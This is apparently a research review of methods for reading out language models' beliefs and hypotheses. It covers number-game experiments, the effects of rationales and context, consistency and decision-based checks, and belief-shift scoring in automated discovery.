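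A null result needs more care than a positive one, because the test can miss a real change. If the true share of "powers of 2" fell from 0.88 to 0.80, comparing the shares in 100 replies per condition would miss the change about two times in three. With only 20 replies per condition, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.14, and even the large shift in the example would be hard to detect. One pair of examples also gives weak support for a claim about a model. It seems better to use perhaps 30 sets of examples and shuffle the labels within each set, so that differences between the sets don't count as noise.

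### What changed when models saw the possible rules

The most relevant evidence on lists comes from *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, which varied how much a prompt revealed about the possible rules. It tested three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The number game used the 146 example sets from Bigelow and Piantadosi that fit at least two of 33 mathematical rules. A second game, with 181 example sets, replaced the numbers with 500 well-known cities and the rules with 18 properties, such as being a capital or lying in Africa.

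For each example set, the study compared the model's yes/no answers with every rule that fits the examples, and recorded how often the narrowest rule matched best. Under strong sampling, this share should rise with the number of examples, and for people it rose steeply. When the models were asked a plain question, their share was mostly no higher than for random answers and barely rose with more examples. GPT-4o's share rose slightly once it had three or four examples.

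Two other prompts made the rules more visible. One, called "Knowledge", first listed the properties of every number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With this prompt, GPT-4o behaved much like people in the number game. GPT-3.5 also came to match the narrowest rule better than the competing rules, but in absolute terms the match improved only a little in the number game and not at all in the city game. Llama's and Mistral's answers changed substantially in the city game and less in the number game, and Gemma showed no clear pattern. The other prompt gave two worked answers with reasons. It helped GPT-4o about as much, but left Llama and Mistral no better than random in the number game.

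When asked directly which numbers belonged to which rule, GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1, but it made little use of this knowledge until the prompt mentioned it. Differences in knowledge also did not explain why some models were more sensitive to coincidences than others.

Both prompts supplied more than a set of hypotheses. The "Knowledge" prompt also described the number in question. When the examples were 64 and 96 and the question was about 49, it stated that both examples are even and that 49 is odd. A model can answer "no" by comparing those descriptions, without weighing any rules. Each worked answer in the other prompt showed how to find one rule and apply it. One accepted 24 after 36, 21, 75 and 84 because all five numbers are divisible by 3, and another rejected 24 after four odd numbers. The models may have learned this strategy from the worked answers, as well as being reminded that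 such rules exist.

The prompts also changed how often the models said yes overall. In the number game, Llama's yes rate fell from 85% with the plain question to 23% with the "Knowledge" prompt, close to the human rate of 24%. GPT-4o's fell from 34% to 25%, while Mistral's rose from 52% to 79%. Part of the shift toward narrow rules could therefore be a change in the models' general tendency to say yes. Testing one prompt that describes only the examples and another that describes unrelated numbers would help separate these effects.

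Each of these questions used a single prompt, so the results show that extra information can change a model's answers, but not that an earlier question does. The models are also old, and later ones favour narrow rules without the extra information, as o1-mini did for Bazigaran and Sohn. The newer models in *CogGym* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) also find a rule without help, and in the trial with 15, 39 and 35 they immediately inferred "odd numbers". For such a model, a list might matter mainly because it names an alternative the model would otherwise have overlooked.

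### What a written rationale does to the answer

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of answers with and without reasoning. The researchers had language models predict what retail customers would do, such as whether a customer would redeem a coupon. In the direct condition, they read the probability of "YES" from the first token of the reply. In the other, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice, and the researchers then read the probability in the same way. The model's weights and the facts in the prompt were the same in both conditions.

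They scored each readout by the chance that it gives a customer who acted a higher probability than one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The direct readout scored higher in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by 0.015 to 0.145. The exception was a model with no training on customer data, whose score on grocery coupons rose by 0.022 with the rationale. The gap was largest in models with more training on the task, especially training that included rationales.

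Several checks suggest that the content of the rationale is the cause. Inserting an empty reasoning block hardly changed the score (0.745 against 0.748). When only the order varied, the score was 0.736 with the verdict before the reasons and 0.649 with the verdict after them. For one model trained on rationales, the rank correlation between its predictions and the best available clue, the customer's past redemption rate, also fell from 0.72 to 0.31. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned that rate.

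The probabilities also became more extreme. For the same model, 87% of those read after a rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98. In the number game, this would happen if the model wrote "the rule is probably powers of 2" and then answered a question about 12 as though that were certain. The probability for 12 would be near 0 in most replies and near 1 in a few, and only an average over many rationales could approach 0.163. Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that averaging over three samples recovered 28% of the loss in ranking, so variation between rationales explained only part of that loss in their tasks.

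In one case, a rationale brought the average probability much closer to the actual rate. On a task where 20% of customers redeemed the coupon, one model's average was 0.76 when read directly and 0.21 after a rationale, although the ranking was slightly worse. The choice of readout might therefore depend on whether an experimenter needs the order of the hypotheses or their weights. The evidence is limited to retail predictions, mostly by fine-tuned versions of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which does not expose its token probabilities, did slightly better when it stated a number before its reasons than after them (0.824 against 0.810).

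Reasoning had the opposite effect in the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues. In their main experiment, each conversation held one game, typically with 22 letters of one kind and 18 of another. The experimenters filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply after every letter but the last, then let it answer from the same history either directly or after reasoning. Direct answers were close to guesses and depended mostly on the last few letters. Answers after reasoning were much better and depended nearly equally on every letter.

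Xue and colleagues consider two explanations. Reasoning might help the model use a count it had already formed, or it might produce the count. They favour the second because, in the transcripts they inspected, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, and used those counts in their answers. The detailed evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from selected transcripts of four small models.

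Both studies fit the view that an answer after reasoning depends heavily on what the model has just written. This dependence helps when the text recovers evidence that the direct answer misses, as in counting, and hurts when the text leaves out something the direct answer used. If the same holds for hypotheses, the weights after reasoning partly result from that reasoning, and we can't infer from them which weights the model would have used without it. The shift toward the prior that the May 2026 study found in thinking mode may be an example.

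An experimenter could test this in the number game with the same branching design. Half of the replies would follow the examples directly and half would follow written reasoning, with an empty reasoning block as a control. The sampling settings should match. For some of the models in the counting study, the two modes used different settings, so that comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of sampling.

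### Longer conversations and changed positions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model's stated views change over a long session. They asked a question, gave the model a task, and asked the question again. In some tasks, the model debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, or the other model tried to persuade it. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by political writers, or did its own research on them, before answering survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

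In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Reading had smaller effects (27.2% for Grok 4 and 13.5% for GPT-5), and research had the smallest, as low as 1.7% for GPT-5. The models were also given tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its statements, while Claude's changed in 40.0%, more often than its statements.

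These percentages are a poor guide to how a list of rules would affect a model's hypotheses. A debate supplies arguments for the other side, and it may be reasonable for a model to change its answer after a good argument. Five yes/no questions about numbers contain no arguments and run to perhaps a hundred words. The questions in the study also have no agreed answer, whereas the examples 8 and 16 determine a correct posterior once we specify the prior and how the examples were sampled.

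Asking the same question before and after is still a useful design, as long as the experimenter measures how often an answer changes by chance. A model that picks one side with a probability of 0.8 every time will give two different answers in 32% of pairs, with no change in belief. Repeating the question after an unrelated task of the same length would measure this background rate. The first question may also affect the second answer, since a model that can see its first answer may stick to it. Leaving the first question out of half of the sessions would show whether it does.

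### Missing evidence and working rules

Direct evidence on hypothesis readouts is missing. None of the experiments in this section has a model write hypotheses about the same examples with and without earlier questions about them. They show, each in a different task, that question order can change a probability, that extra information can change yes/no answers, and that a rationale can change a score. The May 2026 study found differences between readouts, but these don't show whether using one readout would change another. In the "measure-first" condition of *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, the model reads the results of 100 experiments before it proposes claims. It receives new evidence but isn't asked for its beliefs, so the condition doesn't test whether earlier questions affect later hypotheses.

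Some carry-over seems likely in the number game, probably more after a list than after yes/no questions, but this is a guess. Until someone runs the experiment, a few precautions take little effort.

- Ask for self-generated hypotheses first. If one conversation has to contain all three readouts, the yes/no questions should come next and the list last, because the list gives away the most.
- Use a fresh context for each readout, and within the yes/no readout for each number. This removes carry-over entirely, though not the effects of format or reasoning.
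- Vary the order of the examples and of the items on the list. A model's answers may depend on either. If readouts share a conversation, their order should vary as well, apart from a group of conversations that always begins with generation.
- Log the full context of every reply, including the system prompt, earlier turns, any visible reasoning and the sampling settings. Small technical changes can matter. A change in the software that ran the models moved the ranking scores of Kraisingkorn and colleagues by 0.005 to 0.024, as much as some of the effects they were measuring.
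- Report a no-question baseline, meaning the hypotheses the model writes when nothing comes before the request. The report should give the number of replies and the distance that chance alone would produce.

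## Checking the readouts when the right answer is unknown

In the number game, an experimenter can compare every readout with the exact posterior, which a computer can calculate. Nobody can compute the correct posterior for whether a particular patient has heart disease, or for why incomes in a survey rise with education. In such cases, the experimenter can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, whether they predict the model's own choices, and whether they predict what turns out to be true.

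### Consistency without an answer key

Consistency checks don't require knowing the correct probabilities. For instance, the probability that the program accepts 24 must equal the average of its probabilities under the two possible answers for 12, weighted by how likely each answer is. After the examples 8 and 16, the correct posterior gives 12 a probability of 0.163. The probability for 24 rises to 0.36 if the program accepts 12 and falls to 0.11 if it rejects 12. The weighted average is 0.163 × 0.36 + 0.837 × 0.11 = 0.15, which matches the probability the posterior gives 24 directly. An experimenter can ask a model for all four probabilities and do the same calculation on any subject.

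Filbry and colleagues ran their Dutch-book checks on 30 groups of questions about future events. With each question in its own chat, more than half of the groups contained a contradiction for nearly every model and type of check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. With related questions in one chat, Gemini contradicted itself in three groups and Gemma-4-31B-it in one. The checks count any deviation, however small, and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the contradictions between chats are probably noise.

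Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question and to its negation passes many of them. Testing accuracy requires comparing the model's probabilities with actual outcomes. If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of 100 events, about 30 of them should happen. This comparison works for patients or elections, which come in large numbers, but not for a single hypothesis about a single dataset.

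### Accurate beliefs and accurate reports

A model can have an inaccurate belief and report it accurately. It can also report probabilities that match the facts while its choices depend on better information. Suppose three models each see 200 patients, report the probability that each patient has an illness, and decide in a separate conversation whether to order a test. The last three columns show the share of patients who turn out to be ill.

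| Reported probability | Decision | Patients | Ill, model A | Ill, model B | Ill, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Order a test | 40 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.30 | No test | 60 | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.70 | Order a test | 80 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.70 | No test | 20 | 70% | 30% | 90% |

Model C underestimates the risk, so its beliefs are inaccurate. But among patients with the same reported probability, the ones it tests are ill exactly as often as the ones it doesn't test, so its choices give no evidence that its beliefs differ from the probabilities it reports.

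Exactly 30 of the 100 patients that model B rated at 0.30 are ill, so its reports alone look as good as model A's. But 60% of the patients it chose to test are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. Its decisions therefore use information about the patients that the report of 0.30 leaves out.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this comparison into a general test. If the reported probability captures the belief behind an action, then

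P(outcome | report, action) = P(outcome | report)

The reasoning is that a decision-maker's choice can depend on the patient only through the decision-maker's belief about whether the patient is ill. Among patients for whom that belief is the same, any remaining variation in the choices is random and therefore unrelated to who is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the decision-maker's preferences, provided they concern only the action and the outcome. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how a model weighs a missed illness against a needless test.

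The size of a violation is measured by comparing the squared errors of two predictors of the outcome, one trained on the reports alone and the other on both the reports and the actions. For model B, adding the actions would lower the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.16, or by 24%. For models A and C, it would not lower the error.

A model that reports random numbers and acts at random would also pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity condition. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. All three models in the table meet this condition, since they test 40% of the patients rated at 0.30 and 80% of those rated at 0.70.

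They also prove that the two conditions together are all that reports and choices can reveal without assumptions about preferences. A model that meets both conditions behaves, on the cases tested, like some decision-maker who believes the reports, but it might still misreport its own beliefs. For example, if model A halved every probability before reporting it, it would still meet both conditions, because halving loses no information, but its reports would no longer match its beliefs.

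### What the medical tests found

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four diagnosis tasks. Two used real records, on heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a specialist had built for fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

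All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the independence test, so the choices always contained some information that the reports lacked, though usually only a little. Adding the choices improved predictions by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three settings. Averaged by task, the improvement was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Monotonicity was clearly violated only for Llama on fever.

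Noise in the reported probabilities could cause these failures even if the models conceal nothing. When a model reported a probability for the same patient several times, the reports typically varied by about 0.1. This noise makes a single report less informative about the patient. A choice made in a separate conversation is a second noisy measurement based on the same facts, so it can add information about the outcome. Averaging many reports per patient before running the test would show how much of the violation is due to noise.

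The study also ran the averaging check on the reported probabilities, using patient attributes in place of the number 12. No model was consistently the most coherent. Doing well on the decision tests did not guarantee doing well on the averaging check, so an experimenter who cares about both properties has to test both.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

A single report is only one measurement of a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they infer from a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. Three of the prompts ask for a probability, as a number, a range or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for decisions. The log odds of choosing yes in decision j are

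log odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log odds of z

where βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Stated probabilities scatter around z itself. Smolin and Wilder fit α and β for each decision on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. If the answers had nothing in common, these predictions would be no better than chance.

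Nine models gave answers on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one produced no detectable improvement.

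In the best models, the stated numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. The share was considerably lower for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder measure predictive performance above chance, which is 50% of pairs ordered correctly. For example, if the full set of answers orders 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability orders 87%, the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 92%.

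With a capable model and a single event to ask about, 15 further prompts add little, so an experimenter should probably use the calls for more cases or for repeats. The prompts asked for written reasoning before the answer, so the finding doesn't show that a reply with only a number would do as well.

A model's belief depends partly on the reasoning it writes first, so repeating the query matters. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each case and give five probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A probability from one conversation helped predict decisions in another, but usually less well than it predicted decisions that followed the same reasoning.

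A stated probability may also rank cases well without showing when a model will act. The study posed the same decision in three equivalent ways. It told the model to act if the probability was at least one third, told it that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would gain two points or lose one. Weaker models often required a higher probability to take the bet than to act in the other versions. The strongest model came close to the correct threshold in all three, so its stated probability could be compared directly with the threshold in the instructions.

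### Why one event is easier than many hypotheses

In the number game, we can also offer the model a bet that gains four points if the program accepts 12 and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when the probability that the program accepts 12 is above 0.2. The correct posterior puts this probability at 0.163, so a model that follows it should decline the bet but accept one that gains nine points for the same one-point loss, where the threshold is 0.1. Comparing these choices with the model's stated probability for 12 checks that probability without requiring a computed posterior.

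Checking the probability of 12 doesn't check the distribution over rules, because many different distributions give 12 the same probability. A single event that the experimenter has already named needs only one number, because the only alternative is that it doesn't happen. A distribution over five rules needs four numbers, since the fifth follows from the others, and an open-ended set needs a number for every hypothesis, including those nobody has written down. The experimenter could offer bets on individual rules, but each bet has to name its rule, so this becomes a form of candidate-list evaluation and can't reveal a rule that is missing from the list.

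Smolin and Wilder studied only unknowns with two possible states. Their result therefore supports using probability estimates that take little compute for single events, and perhaps for one named hypothesis at a time. It gives little reason to expect a model's first written hypothesis, or a single list of ratings, to summarise a whole distribution equally well.

### Twenty Questions with a growing list

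The Twenty Questions agent that Filbry and colleagues tested adds animals to its list during play. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because a new animal starts at probability zero. The agent instead recomputes all the weights on every turn. The model gives the probability that each animal, old or new, fits all the answers so far. The method discards animals that score below 0.2 and divides the remaining scores by their total. A new animal therefore gets the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start with the same prior as the others.

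The weights now depend on which animals the model proposes. Suppose ten animals, one of them a seal, fit the answers equally well, so each has a weight of 0.1. The model then adds five more species of seal that also fit. Each of the 15 animals now has a weight of about 0.067, and the probability that the answer is a seal has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, although the agent has asked no new question. The agent may then ask its next question about seals. Generating the additions again in a fresh context and comparing each category's total weight between the two runs would expose this error.

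The cutoff of 0.2 can also remove the right answer. Questions such as "Is it large?" have no definite answer for many animals. If the model gives a probability of 0.85 to each of ten answers for the true animal, multiplying them gives a score of 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. The method would discard the animal even if every other candidate fitted worse, and would discard it again if the model proposed it on a later turn. A cutoff relative to the best score would avoid this.

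Overconfidence also misleads the agent by changing which question looks best. Choudhury and colleagues choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty. If knowing the animal determines the answer, the gain depends only on the predicted chance of a yes and is highest, at 1 bit, when that chance is one half. Suppose a whale, a dolphin, a seal and an otter are equally likely. Asking whether the animal has fur gains 1 bit, and asking whether it is a whale gains 0.81. If the readout wrongly gives the whale 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the calculated gain is 0.47 bits for the fur question and 0.61 for the whale question. The agent would ask about the whale, and three times out of four it would still have three animals left.

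Filbry and colleagues use a check that doesn't require knowing the right animal. They ask the model how likely each individual answer is for each animal, multiply these probabilities, and compare the results with the weights the model gives after the whole series of answers. When the model didn't reason, the two sets of weights differed substantially after a few questions. Its final weight on the true animal was also more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an agent that used the multiplied probabilities to choose its questions. Both gaps were smaller when the model reasoned.

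In a further comparison, three reasoning models played about as well when a single prompt described the whole procedure as when they used the external bookkeeping of Choudhury and colleagues. With the single prompt, a model doesn't have to output its list or its weights, so an experimenter can't see why it chose a question. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current beliefs, partly so that people can inspect it.

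### Scoring a discovery by how far a belief moves

A game of Twenty Questions eventually reveals the animal, but automated discovery has no revealed answer to check against, so a system needs another signal of which findings are worth pursuing. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the change in a language model's belief. It proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by writing and running code, and concentrates its search where results have been surprising.

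The readout consists of repeated true/false answers. The model judges a hypothesis n times before seeing the test result and n times after. If it answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, the two beliefs are

before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

A finding counts as a surprise if the belief crosses or reaches 0.5, and the search receives a reward for each surprise.

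There is good evidence that this score measures something useful. Reviewers with graduate degrees in science or engineering agreed with the system on 67% of the hypotheses it identified as surprising. When the search was instead rewarded based on the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%.

However, the rule is sensitive to errors in the readout. With ten answers each time, a fall from six "true" answers to four moves the belief from 0.58 to 0.50 and counts as a surprise. A much larger fall, from ten to one, doesn't count, because the second belief includes the earlier answers and so drops only from 0.92 to 0.55. Random variation can also produce a "surprise" when the model's belief hasn't changed. If the model has a 0.6 chance of answering "true" both before and after seeing the result, this happens about 30% of the time. An experimenter can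 estimate the rate of these false surprises by repeating the second round of questions without showing the result.

The search can also go wrong because the system asks for the model's first belief without including the results of earlier tests, so that belief may be out of date. Fresh contexts normally keep a model's own guesses from influencing its later answers, but earlier test results are evidence that the prior should reflect. Suppose the model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.3 without the earlier results, 0.8 with them, and 0.95 after the new test. The belief appears to move by 0.65, but the new test accounts for only 0.15 of that.

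Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They replaced true/false answers with a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1, and counted a shift of at least 0.3 as a surprise. Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior reduced the average number of surprises from 85 to 53 per run of 200 hypotheses, a net fall of about 37%. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, so retrieved findings can evidently move a prior away from the eventual result as well as toward it.

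Experts gave a similar but somewhat lower estimate. They judged that earlier findings already substantially implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. These samples are small, but they confirm that the problem isn't just a quirk of the model's answers.

Correcting the score alone did not improve the search. Using the updated prior in the reward barely changed the number of surprises that remained after the correction. That number rose by 31% only when the system also skipped hypotheses whose priors had already shifted substantially after earlier findings, and favoured hypotheses unlike those it had tested. Experimenters who correct a readout should therefore check that the decisions based on it also improve.

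### Choosing a readout for a purpose

For each purpose below, the suggested check works without a computed posterior, although the first one needs cases whose outcomes eventually become known.

| Purpose | Readout | Main fault | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Yes/no questions or a stated probability for each event | The answer may leave out information that the model's choices use | Ask for choices in separate contexts and test whether they predict the outcome beyond what the stated probability does |
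| Ranking known explanations | Candidate-list evaluation, with an item for "some other explanation" | The ratings depend on which explanations are on the list and how the experimenter words them | Delete the leading explanation and see whether its probability moves to "some other explanation" |
| Finding unlisted explanations | Self-generated hypotheses, collected in many fresh contexts | The model may never write an explanation that it would rate highly | Collect proposals from people or other models and have the model rate those it never wrote |
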